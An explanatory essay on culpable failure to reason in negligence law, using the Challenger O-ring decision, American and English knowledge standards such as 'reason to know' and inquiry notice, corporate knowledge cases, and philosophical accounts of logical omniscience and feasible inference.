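# Culpable Failure to Reason and the Negligence Standard of Reasonable Inference

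## What a culpable failure to reason is

A culpable failure to reason occurs when a person is at fault for not drawing a conclusion that their own information supported. A doctor has two test results that together point to a dangerous illness but never connects them. A driver sees a ball roll into the road and does not think that a child may run after it. The conclusion each person fails to draw is a missed inference. In law, the problem arises mainly in negligence, which is the failure to take the care a reasonable person would take in the circumstances. Philosophers disagree about whether a person can deserve blame for not having a thought.

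### The Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch from Florida, killing all seven crew members. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, known as the Rogers Commission, traced the loss to the seals in a joint of the right solid rocket motor. The contractor Morton Thiokol built these motors in stacked segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the hot gas inside. At ignition the joint opens slightly and the O-rings have to move into the gap within a fraction of a second, but cold rubber is stiffer and moves more slowly.

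The shuttle had flown 24 times before. After several of those flights, engineers had found O-rings that the gas had eroded, or soot where gas had got past a ring. They called this second problem blow-by. The worst blow-by in a joint of this type had come in January 1985, on the coldest launch to date, when the O-rings were at a calculated 53°F. So on the evening of 27 January 1986, with temperatures forecast in the twenties, Thiokol's engineers recommended by teleconference that NASA not launch below 53°F. NASA's booster managers objected. Thiokol's managers left the line for half an hour, overruled their engineers and came back recommending launch.

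The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that a careful analysis of the flight history would have revealed the link between cold and O-ring damage, and that neither NASA nor Thiokol had carried one out. The managers considered temperature that night, but they compared only the flights that had suffered damage, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. The pattern appears when the undamaged flights are included. Damage occurred on 3 of the 20 flights with O-rings at 66°F or above, and on all 4 flights with O-rings at 63°F or below.

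How likely is that by luck? Suppose that temperature made no difference, so that the 7 damaged flights fell at random among the 24. There are 346,104 ways to pick 7 flights out of 24. If all 4 cold flights are to be among the 7, the other 3 must come from the 20 warm ones, and there are 1,140 ways to pick those. So the chance is

1,140 / 346,104 ≈ 0.0033,

or about 0.3%, roughly one in 300.

That number deserves some suspicion because whoever draws the line between 63°F and 66°F has already seen the results. In a passage printed in the Los Angeles Times (1986), the Commission instead counted by air temperature and found damage on 4 of 21 launches at 61°F or above and on every colder launch. The same calculation then gives 5,985/346,104, or about 1.7%, which is evidence five times weaker but in the same direction. Four flights also don't justify the Commission's statement that damage became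 almost certain below 65°F. If the true rate in the cold were only one in two, all four flights would still show damage about 6% of the time. Ring damage also didn't necessarily mean losing a shuttle, since all 24 flights had come home. The record did support a more modest conclusion, which was enough for deciding whether to wait for a warmer day: cold made a known and potentially fatal problem worse, and nobody knew how much worse it would get some twenty degrees below anything they had tried.

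### Lacking a fact, not inquiring, not inferring, inferring badly

People who miss a true conclusion can look much the same afterwards, even if they went wrong in different ways. They may have lacked a fact, failed to look for a fact they had reason to look for, had what they needed but not drawn the conclusion, or reasoned badly. The Challenger launch has examples of all four, mostly in different people.

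According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the NASA officials with the final say did not know the recent history of the O-rings, that Thiokol had first advised against the launch, or that its engineers still opposed it. At about 11:30 that night, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, spoke to Arnold Aldrich, the program manager two levels above him, about the stormy seas that might delay recovery of the spent boosters. Mulloy did not mention the argument he had just had with Thiokol, because he thought the matter belonged to his level and had been settled there. Aldrich could not have inferred the O-ring problem from the weather at sea.

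The failure to inquire had begun years earlier. In a 1977 pressure test, the joint opened under load, although according to the design analysis it should have closed. Thiokol's engineers doubted this would cause significant trouble and scheduled no tests to check.

The Commission's finding about the flight history describes a failure to infer. The two organisations had the relevant facts, but nobody compared them. This needed no specialist method. Someone with a list of the flights, their temperatures and their damage could have sorted them into four groups (cold or warm, damaged or not) in a few minutes.

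Leaving out the undamaged flights is a textbook case of bad inference. Someone on the teleconference made another when they pointed out that a flight at 75°F had also had blow-by, as if this refuted the engineers. The engineers had claimed that cold makes blow-by worse, not that only cold causes it, and the soot on the 53°F flight was much blacker and covered a much longer arc of the joint. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, gave a third example, which he called "a kind of Russian roulette". The shuttle flies with eroded O-rings, nothing happens, and people conclude that the next flight is less risky than they had thought.

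Not inquiring and not inferring often occur together, and in this case they are hard to separate. Edward Tufte, a specialist in data display, has argued that the Thiokol engineers had the information they needed, and that the launch would have been stopped if they had put it in one clear chart. Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), writing with Roger Boisjoly, one of those engineers, reply that Tufte got the facts wrong. The engineers knew the O-ring temperatures for only two of the shuttle flights. Boisjoly had asked for launch temperatures and much other data in September 1985, and received none of it. Even with the air temperatures, someone would have had to work out how long each shuttle had stood on the pad and in what weather, and people don't do that work for a variable no one thinks is relevant. People did not collect the temperatures because they had not inferred that temperature mattered,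 and without that data, those who came to suspect that it mattered could not show it.

Boisjoly had an obvious interest in this defence, but it seems a good one for the engineers. They suspected the truth, asked for the means to test it, and argued for caution when they didn't get them. The defence is much weaker for the people who could have supplied the data. The cruder count by air temperature already shows the pattern, and NASA could presumably have found out easily how warm it had been on its launch days. One person can therefore miss an inference because they lack the facts, while another misses it because they failed to inquire. A verdict on "NASA" or "Thiokol" as a whole obscures this difference.

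### The elements of negligence

In American and English private law, a claimant in negligence must establish duty, breach, causation and damage. The defendant must have owed the claimant a duty of care and breached it by conduct that fell below the standard of care, which is the level of conduct against which a court measures the actor. The breach must have caused the harm, and the claimant must have suffered damage of a kind for which courts award compensation. American courts usually split causation into two questions, whether the harm would have happened anyway and whether it was closely enough connected to the breach. English judges call the second question remoteness.

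The standard of care is the conduct and judgment of a reasonable person, an imagined person who takes due care. In *Blyth v Birmingham Waterworks* (1856), Baron Alderson defined negligence as omitting to do what a reasonable man would do, or doing what a prudent and reasonable man would not, and English lawyers still quote his definition. That case also involved cold weather. A plug in the company's water main had held for about 25 years until an extraordinary frost made it leak and flood a house. The court held that the company had to guard against the frosts of ordinary years, but not against that one. What a careful person must guard against depends a great deal on what they could foresee, and the managers on the teleconference, unlike the water company, had the forecast in front of them.

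Judges in both countries use foreseeability, in varying ways, to decide whether there was a duty at all, whether the conduct was careless, and which consequences the defendant must answer for. In both systems, it is generally enough that a reasonable person would have foreseen the general kind of harm that occurred, even if not the exact sequence of events. Boisjoly had warned of that kind of harm in writing six months before the accident, when he told his vice president that a repeat of recent blow-by in one of these joints could cost human lives.

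A missed inference matters mostly under breach. The careless conduct is an act, such as launching a shuttle, that someone who had drawn the conclusion would not have done, and nobody owes damages for the thought alone. This complicates causation, because the claimant has to show that proper care would have prevented the harm, which in these cases means that the defendant would have drawn the conclusion and also acted on it. Challenger illustrates the difficulty, though this is not an account of any lawsuit. William Lucas, who directed the NASA center responsible for the boosters, testified that he would have objected to the launch had he known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed it, and the Commission thought it highly unlikely that the decision-makers would have launched if they had known everything. But Robison and colleagues point out that NASA had received a full briefing on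 the damaged seals in August 1985 and had decided to keep flying during a redesign. People who had kept flying despite one alarming conclusion about the joint might have done so despite another.

### Liability, guilt and blame

Someone who loses a negligence case is liable, which means they have to pay. A person can be liable even if nobody behaved wickedly and they were not careless themselves, because in both countries an employer generally has to pay for an employee's negligence on the job. The claimant only has to show that the case is more likely true than not.

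Criminal guilt can lead to punishment, and a prosecutor in either country must prove it beyond reasonable doubt. For manslaughter and similar offences, the carelessness must usually be much worse than would support a claim for damages. Many crimes require that the defendant was aware of the risk, so a defendant who failed to infer it has a defence.

Moral blame is a judgment about the person, and it need not come from a court. Robison and colleagues offer a workable test of fault, which requires settling whether the person was competent, whether they acted voluntarily, and what they knew or believed, or "should and could have known". What someone could have known depends on what was available to them and what they were able to do with it, while what they should have known depends on what it was reasonable to expect of them. Robison and colleagues admit that the hard part is applying the test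 to particular cases.

The three judgments differ most plainly in cases involving luck. On earlier flights, managers accepted worn seals because the previous flight had survived. Nobody was hurt, so there was no damage and no claim in negligence. Yet the managers' reasoning was the same as on the night of the teleconference, and it is difficult to see why it should deserve less blame because those flights landed safely.

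People can also feel guilty without being to blame. Some of the Thiokol engineers who fought the Challenger launch felt guilty about it for a long time afterwards, according to KIOS's *40 years after Challenger* (2026), an anniversary report from an American public radio station. They had drawn the right conclusion and said so.

### Whose reasoning sets the measure

Any standard for missed inferences has to say whose reasoning counts. One candidate is a perfect reasoner, who believes everything that follows from their existing beliefs, which philosophers call logical omniscience. No one could meet that standard, and the Challenger record helps show why. Between 1981 and 1986, O-ring damage appeared in different joints and at different places around the joint. The putty that shielded the rings changed when the manufacturer withdrew the original product. The air pressure in the pre-flight leak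 check rose from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch, and the higher pressure could push a ring out of position. Four test motors had fired on the ground with O-rings at 47°F to 50°F, and their seals had held. Temperature was one possible cause among many, and it stands out now partly because everyone knows the outcome, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias.

Suppose an engineer checks twenty variables (an invented number) that are unrelated to each other and to the damage. The chance that at least one of them shows a pattern as striking as one in 300 is about 6%, so an engineer who raised the alarm at every such pattern would raise a fair number of false alarms. The case for temperature avoids this problem because Boisjoly had suspected temperature on physical grounds since the cold flight of January 1985, rather than finding it by searching through many variables. Within weeks of that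 flight, his colleague Arnold Thompson had squeezed an O-ring between two plates and then moved them apart to see how fast the rubber would follow. At 100°F it never lost contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F for more than ten minutes.

The other candidate is the actor's own best effort, which looks too lenient. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, concluded that the launch was a mistake rather than misconduct, the end of a long process in which people at NASA came to see the damage as normal. Suppose that she is right and everyone involved was sincere. Robert Lund, the Thiokol vice president who presented the engineers' recommendation and then joined in reversing it, told the Commission that he and his colleagues had ended up trying to prove that the motor would fail, when their job had always been to show that it was ready. "I should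 have detected that, but I did not," he said. He may well have been doing his best. NASA's former head of reliability, Will Willoughby, was no doubt doing his best too. He declared that "Statistics don't count for anything", according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989). Under a standard of honest effort, an official who holds that view has no reason to sort the flights by temperature and can't be blamed for not doing so. In general, the less people think, the less they can be blamed for under this standard.

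The measure therefore has to lie somewhere between the two, and someone has to decide which conclusions it covers. It seems fair to expect booster managers who had had a year since the coldest of the 24 flights to have seen the pattern in them. No one could have worked out that the joint would fail on that particular morning.

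## When the law treats a person as knowing what they could have inferred

Many legal rules hold people responsible only for what they knew. Because this alone would favour the least curious defendants, lawmakers often extend the rules to anyone who "had reason to know", "was on notice" or "should have known". Lawyers call this constructive knowledge, which is knowledge that the law attributes to someone who did not have it. The differences between these phrases can decide cases, because some cover only conclusions a person could have drawn from information they already had, while others also require them to investigate.

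### Four ways to count as knowing

A person has actual knowledge when they have learned the fact itself and believe it. The court adds nothing to what was in their head, and they have nothing left to look for. (American and English criminal courts also treat as knowing some people who suspect the truth and deliberately avoid confirming it, which lawyers call wilful blindness.)

The usual American definition of "reason to know" comes from section 12 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the law of civil wrongs by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The Restatement doesn't bind courts, but American judges often adopt it. Under section 12, a person has reason to know a fact if the information they have would lead a reasonably intelligent person, or one with "the superior intelligence of the actor", to infer that fact or to act on the assumption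 that it is true. The court attributes to the actor only the inference from information they already had, so they had no duty to search for more.

The words about superior intelligence work in one direction only. A clever actor answers for what a clever person would have inferred, but a slow one still answers for what a reasonable person would have inferred. (Section 289 applies a similar rule to carelessness generally.)

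The alternative in section 12 about acting on an assumption can't be read literally. A careful person treats every gun as loaded, including one that almost certainly isn't, so a literal reading would give anyone who picks up a gun reason to know that it is loaded. The official comment avoids this result by requiring that the person would think the fact "so highly probable" that they would act on it. Reason to know therefore requires strong evidence, whereas ordinary care can require a precaution against a small chance of harm.

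Inquiry notice requires weaker evidence, because the circumstances only have to raise the question of whether a fact is true. Under section 19 of California's Civil Code, a person who actually knows of circumstances that would make a prudent person inquire about a fact has constructive notice of it if the inquiry might have revealed it. The court treats the person as having doubted, investigated and learned whatever the investigation would have revealed, so this person did have to go and look. They are not on notice if looking would have revealed nothing.

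In the Restatement's sense, a person "should know" a fact if a reasonable person would have found it out while performing a duty owed to someone else. The person may have had no information that suggested it. For example, a shopkeeper who has to keep the floor safe for customers should know about a spill that a routine check would have found. The court treats the shopkeeper as having made the check and done any reasoning needed to understand the result. Lawyers also use "should have known" much more loosely, so it is worth checking which meaning a particular rule has.

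In the English case *Baden v Société Générale* (1983), which concerned a bank's part in a breach of trust, Mr Justice Peter Gibson set out a comparable scale of five kinds of knowledge. One is knowing circumstances that would indicate the facts to an honest and reasonable person, which closely matches reason to know. Another is knowing circumstances that would put such a person on inquiry, which closely matches inquiry notice. Later English judges have doubted how useful the scale is.

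### The same heater under each test

In a hypothetical case, a landlord lets a flat with a gas heater that has begun to leak carbon monoxide, a poisonous gas with no smell. He owes his tenant a yearly safety check, as landlords in England do, and this year's is overdue. The tenant phones to say she has had headaches all week and wonders whether something in the flat is causing them. He sympathises and thinks no more about it.

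The landlord doesn't know that the heater is leaking. He probably has no reason to know either, because headaches have many causes and a reasonable person would not infer a leak from one call. But he is on inquiry notice, because a prudent landlord would ask a few questions and send someone round, and that person would find the leak. He also should know about the leak, whether or not the tenant had called, because the check he owed her would have found it.

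The answers change as the landlord's information changes:

| What the landlord has | Actual knowledge | Reason to know | Inquiry notice | Should know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, but the yearly check is overdue | No | No | No | Yes |
| The call about headaches | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Also: the headaches stop when she goes out, her guests get them too, and he has seen fresh soot around the heater | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
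| Also: an engineer's report of the leak, which he has read and believed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the landlord were a heating engineer, the soot alone might give him reason to know. The neat progression in the table also depends on his duty to check. A neighbour who came for tea, heard about the headaches and saw the soot might have reason to know of the leak, but she would have no duty to test the heater.

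### Doe v. City of Los Angeles

*Doe v. City of Los Angeles* (2007), decided by the Supreme Court of California, concerned the boundary between inferring and inquiring. Two men in their forties had sued the city and the Boy Scouts of America, alleging that a police officer had sexually abused them in the 1970s, when they were boys in a scouting programme that the police ran. Such claims normally had to be brought by the claimant's 26th birthday. A California statute extended the deadline for claims against an organisation that "knew or had reason to know, or was otherwise on notice" of unlawful sexual conduct by one of its people and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a repetition. The men conceded that they could not allege actual knowledge, so their claims depended on the phrases "had reason to know" and "was otherwise on notice". At this stage the judges had to assume that the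 factual allegations were true, and they made no finding on them.

The plaintiffs read "reason to know" as imposing a duty to inquire. According to their complaints, other officers commonly knew that this man took boys from the programme to his home. The plaintiffs also alleged that he gave the boys alcohol and presents there and elsewhere, that he was friends with a known pornographer, and that colleagues had seen him with a young boy in Thailand. They argued that anyone who looked into this would have discovered the abuse. The Court of Appeal also used the inquiry-notice definition from section 19, but applied it strictly and ruled against them. At oral argument in the Supreme Court, the plaintiffs seemed to give up their reading of "reason to know", and they argued instead that the words "otherwise on notice" imposed the duty to inquire.

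The Boy Scouts read "reason to know" as presumed actual knowledge. On this view, a claimant has to show that the defendant must have realised that abuse was happening, given the facts it knew.

The Supreme Court of California rejected both readings and adopted section 12 of the Restatement. The plaintiffs' reading was too broad because "reason to know" covers only what a reasonable person would have inferred from the facts the actor already had. The Boy Scouts' reading was too narrow because the statute already covered defendants who "knew", so "reason to know" would add nothing if it also meant actual knowledge. The court's test therefore covers a supervisor who honestly failed to draw an inference that a reasonable person would have drawn, while the Boy Scouts' test would not.

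The legislative history showed that lawmakers had added "otherwise on notice" so that an organisation could not plead ignorance just because nobody had filed a formal complaint. The court left the phrase's exact meaning open, because the claims would have failed even if it imposed a duty to inquire. The claims required that the defendants knew, had reason to know, or were otherwise on notice of past unlawful sexual conduct with a minor by this particular officer. The plaintiffs had alleged that he was a danger to boys, that other officers had abused scouts, and that the programme was badly supervised. The court unanimously held that these allegations were not enough.

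The definitions seem right, but the judges may have misapplied them. They took the plaintiffs' own argument as conceding the point instead of working out what a reasonable person who knew everything in the complaints would have concluded about the officer's past. Someone who knew that a man in his position gave boys alcohol and pornography at home, and travelled abroad to be with another boy, might well have thought it highly probable that he had already abused one. In the court's defence, the plaintiffs had mostly pleaded the risk, and the same information can establish a risk without establishing a past crime. The risk alone would have been a good reason to keep the officer away from the programme, and it is what matters most in an ordinary claim for careless supervision, but it did not satisfy a statute about past conduct.

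### Knowledge scattered through an organisation

In an organisation, the facts needed to draw an inference may be split between employees. American courts generally treat a company as knowing what any one employee learns in the course of their work, but they disagree about whether they may combine what different employees know.

The leading case for adding together what a company's employees know is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), decided by the First Circuit, a federal appeals court in Boston. Banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, a customer handed a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. The bank filed no reports until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena. A jury convicted it of 31 felonies. The trial judge had told the jurors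 that if employee A knew one part of the reporting rule, B another and C a third, the bank knew them all.

The bank objected that this instruction let the jury convict it for poor internal communications. The First Circuit upheld the instruction as "not only proper but necessary". The judges reasoned that large companies divide knowledge among their staff, and should not be able to plead innocence because no one employee held enough of it to understand its full significance.

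The case supports pooling less strongly than that language suggests. Pooled knowledge was not enough to convict, since the jury also had to find that the bank acted wilfully, either through an employee or through "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. The prosecution also did not really need to pool knowledge, because there was evidence that individual employees knew all the relevant facts. A former teller testified that she had known the withdrawals were reportable, and that a head teller knew it too and had once deliberately not filed a report because the man was "a good customer". The jury may still have relied on the bank's indifference as an institution, since it acquitted that head teller and another of aiding the offences.

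The D.C. Circuit (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to combine employees' knowledge to establish what their company knew in *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation*. The company (SAIC) advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling radioactive material. It had promised to be free of conflicts of interest, but it also worked for businesses with a stake in that recycling. The government sued under the False Claims Act, a federal statute against defrauding the government. The Act requires the defendant to have acted knowingly, which Congress defined to include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, but not negligence. The trial judge told the jury to combine what all the employees knew into "one collective pool of information". The jury found damages of about $1.97 million, which the judge tripled, and penalties brought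 the total to about $6.5 million.

The appeals judges threw out the fraud verdict because the instruction allowed the jury to find fraud even if nobody at SAIC had known (or been recklessly unaware) of both the commission's contract and the conflicting work, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to find conflicts. Quoting an earlier case, they described this as "piecing together scraps of 'innocent' knowledge". They distinguished *Bank of New England* because the wrongful intent there had depended on particular employees, and because Congress had already dealt with companies that divide up knowledge. Evidence that a contractor's structure kept it from learning the truth may itself prove deliberate ignorance or recklessness. The breach-of-contract verdict stood, since a company can break a contract without knowing it but cannot commit fraud that way.

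### Directors and warning signs

Judges in Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, have faced the same problem with boards of directors, who know little of what happens in a factory unless somebody tells them. Under the rule named after *Caremark*, a 1996 decision of the Delaware Court of Chancery, shareholders who want to hold directors liable for poor oversight must show bad faith. *The Caremark Chimera* (2019), by the law firm Goodwin, explains that they must show that directors "were conscious of the fact that they were not doing their jobs" or ignored red flags. This test is lenient on missed inferences, because a director who read the warnings and honestly failed to see what they meant may have been careless but probably did not act in bad faith.

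The Supreme Court of Delaware's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned directors who allegedly never received the warnings. A 2015 listeria outbreak at Blue Bell Creameries, a large ice cream maker, killed three customers, according to the legal news site Mondaq. A shareholder sued the directors. Skadden (2019), another law firm, reports that managers had learned from tests that some plants were contaminated with listeria, but this information "never made its way to the board". According to Troutman (2019), the complaint alleged that the board had no regular time for discussing food safety, that no process required managers to keep the board informed, and that managers gave it only the good news.

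The court let the claim go forward without deciding whether the allegations were true. The directors argued that the company complied with food regulations. As Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) recounts, the judges answered that nominal compliance did not imply any board-level system for monitoring food safety. Directors must at least try to set one up. A commentary in Food Safety News' *The Blue Bell ice cream listeria outbreak and its fallout* (2019) suggests that the claim might have failed if the board had taken even one modest step, such as scheduling a discussion of food safety every quarter or twice a year. The directors' alleged fault was that they had arranged no way of hearing about the listeria, so the judges did not have to assume that they knew about it or could have inferred it from reports they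 never saw.

### An inference that nobody could draw

Drawing a conclusion from facts takes more than adding them together. In the instruction to the Bank of New England jury, A, B and C each knew part of a rule, and the parts added up to the whole rule. In SAIC's case, one employee might know about the promise to the commission and another about the recycling client, but neither fact alone reveals the conflict of interest. To infer it, someone has to know both facts and consider them together. If nobody at the company knew both, nobody there could have made the inference.

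A court could still impute the conclusion, but it would be hard to know where to stop. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees and each knows a different relevant fact. Those facts form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three. If the company counts as knowing whatever follows from any pair or set of three, the court is holding it to something close to logical omniscience, and each new employee makes the standard harder to meet.

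The best argument for pooling, from *Bank of New England*, is that companies decide who learns what and could otherwise profit from keeping people uninformed. That is a serious worry, but courts can address it by asking whether a reasonably run organisation would have given these facts to one person, and whether that person would then have seen what they meant. If so, the company was careless and can owe damages without anyone claiming that it knew. If the gap was deliberate or reckless, a statute like the False Claims Act also covers it. If the company was merely muddled, it seems right that it should pay for negligence or breach of contract but not for fraud.

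On the night before the Challenger launch, program manager Arnold Aldrich heard about rough seas but not about the O-rings. One could pool what NASA's staff knew and say that NASA knew of the engineers' objections when it launched, but that would not have let Aldrich infer the danger. The stronger criticism is that NASA's chain of command allowed a dispute about a potentially fatal fault to end without reaching him.

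## Which conclusions a finite reasoner could have reached

Under section 12 of the Restatement, a person has reason to know whatever a reasonably intelligent person would infer from the same information. This leaves open how much such a person would infer, but it can't be everything that follows, because even simple information has consequences that nobody has worked out. Philosophers have proposed several ways of identifying the conclusions that a particular reasoner could have drawn with the information, time and ability it had.

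### Logical omniscience

Logicians often represent a person's beliefs by the set of possible worlds, or complete ways things might be, that the person has not ruled out. In this model, which Jaakko Hintikka developed in the early 1960s, you believe something if it is true in every one of those worlds. Suppose you believe that the shop is shut on Sundays and that today is Sunday. Both are true in every world you have not ruled out, and the shop is shut in every world where both are true, so in this model you also believe that the shop is shut. Bjerring and Skipper, in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, point out that the same argument applies to every consequence of your beliefs, however remote. You also believe every logical truth in this model, because logical truths are true in all possible worlds.

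Replacing belief with degrees of confidence doesn't help. If A entails B, then B is true whenever A is and perhaps at other times too, so

P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) ≥ P(A).

Skipper and Bjerring note in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents* that anyone who is 80% confident that it is raining should be at least 80% confident that it is raining or snowing. That inference is easy, but the probability axioms require at least as much confidence in B as in A whenever A entails B, even if nobody has noticed the entailment. They also require complete certainty in every logical truth, including those that would take a thousand pages to prove.

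No person comes close to logical omniscience, even in multiplication. The number 2^67 − 1, which is 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. This follows from arithmetic that everyone accepts, so a logically omniscient schoolchild would know it. Yet the French scholar Marin Mersenne listed the number as a prime in 1644. Édouard Lucas proved in 1876 that it was not prime, but he did not find its factors. The American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole published them in 1903.

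Checking Cole's answer by hand takes 108 single-digit multiplications and some adding up, which is less than an afternoon's work. Finding it is another matter. A known theorem narrows the search, because every prime factor of this number must be one more than a multiple of 134. Even so, the smaller factor is the 1,445,580th number on that list. Someone who tried them in order, one a minute for eight hours a day, would get there in a little over eight years. (Cole used better methods.)

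Some philosophers defend logical omniscience as an ideal that real people fall short of. Dogramaci, in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, argues that it is indefensible even as a requirement on an ideally rational person. Either way, logical omniscience would make a poor standard of care, even for computers, because a machine with limited memory and time can derive only some of the consequences of what it has stored.

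### Why obvious steps don't make an obvious conclusion

Bjerring and Skipper show that even the more modest requirement to believe the obvious consequences of one's beliefs leads to logical omniscience. A long proof is a chain of short steps, each of them obvious. If you believe the premises and every obvious consequence of your beliefs, then you believe the result of the first step. You then believe the result of the second step, because it is an obvious consequence of what you now believe, and so on to the end of the proof.

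Hintikka later suggested adding impossible worlds, in which a proposition can be true while its consequences are false. But if anything can happen in those worlds, a person in the model might believe that it is cold and wet without believing that it is cold, which would make them someone who can't reason at all.

Bjerring and Skipper's solution is to separate what a person believes from what they can infer. They represent the person's ability by a set of inference rules, R, and a number of steps, n. A conclusion is a trivial consequence of some premises, for that person, if they can derive it from them in at most n applications of the rules in R. An experienced logician has a larger n than a first-year student.

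In this sense of reach, someone may be able to reach a second statement from a first, and a third from the second, but not the third from the first. Suppose they can take only one step, which is to infer one half of an "and" statement. From "(A and B) and (A and B)" they can reach "A and B", and from "A and B" they can reach A. They can't reach A from the first statement, because that takes two steps.

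This matters in a courtroom. A barrister can lead a witness through ten steps, secure agreement that each was obvious, and then suggest that the conclusion was obvious too. That doesn't follow. If a person has a 95% chance of taking each step unprompted, and the chances are independent, they complete all ten only about 60% of the time. (The 95% is invented for illustration.)

### Counting steps

Two hypothetical hospital cases are closer to ordinary negligence than Cole's number is. In the first, with invented figures, a nurse has to give a child 0.1 mg of a drug per kilogram. The child weighs 12 kg, so the dose should be 1.2 mg, but someone has misplaced the decimal point and the chart says 12 mg. The nurse has the weight and the dose per kilogram in front of her, and to give the charted dose she has to open six vials, when one is usually more than enough.

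In the other case, a man who had a knee operation three weeks ago sees a doctor because he is suddenly short of breath. He mentions that his calf is sore and swollen. The doctor knows that leg surgery makes blood clots more likely, that a clot can make the calf swell, and that part of a clot can travel to the lungs and cause breathlessness. But he doesn't connect these facts, decides the man is anxious, and sends him home.

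Counting steps gives sensible results for both the nurse and the doctor. The nurse needed one multiplication and one comparison. The doctor needed a few more steps, and they were not strictly logical, since the facts only make a clot likely enough to test for. But Bjerring and Skipper leave open which rules R contains, so one can add the rules of thumb that doctors use.

The factorisation is a problem for the definition, which measures the length of the derivation and ignores the search for it. Once someone has the two factors, the derivation takes only a few hundred very easy steps, so any n large enough to cover a day of bookkeeping would imply that a bookkeeper could have reached Cole's result. Skipper and Bjerring remark that a measure based on time would serve their purposes equally well. It would be much better for judging people, provided that it included the time spent on failed attempts.

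Bjerring and Skipper's informal test of competence has a similar gap. They suggest that a competent reasoner can immediately answer "yes" when asked whether an obvious consequence is true. But the question supplies the conclusion. If a colleague had asked the doctor whether the patient could have a clot on the lung, he would probably have said yes and ordered a scan. He missed the inference because neither he nor anyone else asked the question.

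### Feasible and apparently useful inferences

Christopher Cherniak's *Minimal Rationality* (1986) holds that a rational agent makes some, though not necessarily all, of the feasible inferences from its beliefs that seem useful for getting what it wants. On this view, a conclusion is within reach if the inference is feasible for the reasoner and seems useful at the time. The usefulness condition is needed because any belief has endless easy consequences that are worthless. From "it is raining" one can infer "it is raining or snowing", then "it is raining or snowing or Tuesday", and someone who drew every feasible inference of this sort would never do anything else.

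Which inferences are feasible depends on the kind of reasoner. In *Feasible Inferences* (1981), Cherniak argued that very little of what makes an inference easy for a typical human can be shown to hold for all agents. An agent must be able to make some inferences, but we can't work out which ones by philosophical reflection alone. So we need evidence about how people think to set the values of n and R, which Bjerring and Skipper leave open.

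This account gives the right result in the factorisation case, because the search was not feasible for most people and few had any use for the answer. The nurse's check, however, was easy and plainly useful to anyone who wanted to keep the child safe.

The diagnosis is a harder case. Once the doctor has settled on anxiety, he sees no use in thinking about the man's calf. If apparent usefulness means what seems useful to the doctor, then the sooner he stops wondering, the fewer conclusions count as within his reach. Skipper and Bjerring report that Ellery Eells made much the same objection to Ian Hacking's theory of "personal" probability, namely that it would count people as rational so long as they were unaware of their own incoherence. One can avoid this by asking what would have seemed useful to a careful doctor, but then the standard of care, more than apparent usefulness, determines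 what he should have inferred. Cherniak was also asking a more basic question than whether someone was careful. He wanted to know how little rationality someone can have and still count as having beliefs, and nobody loses that status by missing one diagnosis.

### Ability and opportunity

Another approach is to say that a conclusion was within reach if the person had the general ability to draw conclusions of that kind and a fair opportunity to use it. Opportunity includes having the information to hand, having enough time, and not being prevented by something like a fire alarm. (Whether this is also enough for blame is a further question.)

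Cole evidently had both the ability and the opportunity. The bookkeeper can do each division but doesn't have the eight years needed to do them all. The nurse has the ability, and she also has the opportunity on a quiet ward, but perhaps not when the child's heart has stopped and someone is shouting for the drug. The doctor had all three facts and a patient in front of him, so it makes no difference whether he thought it useful to consider the calf.

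Mona Simion develops a view along these lines in *Evidence as Knowledge Indicators*, a chapter of her book *Resistance to Evidence* (2024). For her, a fact e gives you evidence for a proposition p if you are in a position to know e and e raises the probability of p on your total evidence, so that P(p | e) > P(p). You are in a position to know a fact if you have a capacity for gaining knowledge that, in reasoners of your type, can easily take in that fact.

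"Easily" involves three conditions. First, the fact must be of a kind that such reasoners can process. A car in the driveway is evidence to an adult that the owner is home, but not to Simion's three-year-old son. Second, it must be within the limited number of facts they can take in at one time. Third, it must be available in their surroundings, like a newspaper on the table but unlike a letter under the doormat. When someone has enough evidence that meets these conditions and still doesn't form the belief, Simion thinks their capacity is malfunctioning, like lungs that fail to take up oxygen.

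Timothy Williamson objects that you might be able to attend to any one of several facts but not to all of them together. If a conclusion is probable only given all of them, it would be wrong to treat it as probable on your evidence. Simion agrees, and avoids this problem by counting only as many facts as a person can take in at once, starting with the most easily available. The doctor's three facts are few enough to take in at once. But if the operation had been recorded on page 40 of an old file, it might not have been available, and the other two facts point to a clot less strongly.

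The phrase "reasoners of your type" is meant to exclude excuses based on prejudice. A man too biased to believe a woman's testimony still has the same basic capacities as people who can believe it, so he ought to believe her. Simion admits that this raises a question about how to choose the type and calls the problem mild, but it looks serious for deciding fault. An exhausted junior doctor can be classed as a human being, a doctor or an exhausted junior doctor, and what counts as "easily" may differ for each type.

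### What others may expect

In *Should have known* (2017), Sanford Goldberg argues that you should have known something if you don't know it and another person has, or would have, legitimate expectations about what you know that you could meet only by knowing it. Some of these expectations come from social practices, including professional roles, and others come from more general moral and epistemic standards.

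A child's parents are entitled to expect a nurse to notice a tenfold overdose, but no one in 1903 was entitled to expect a colleague to know the factors of 2^67 − 1. The man with the swollen calf is entitled to expect a doctor, but not a physics teacher who knows the same three facts, to think of a clot.

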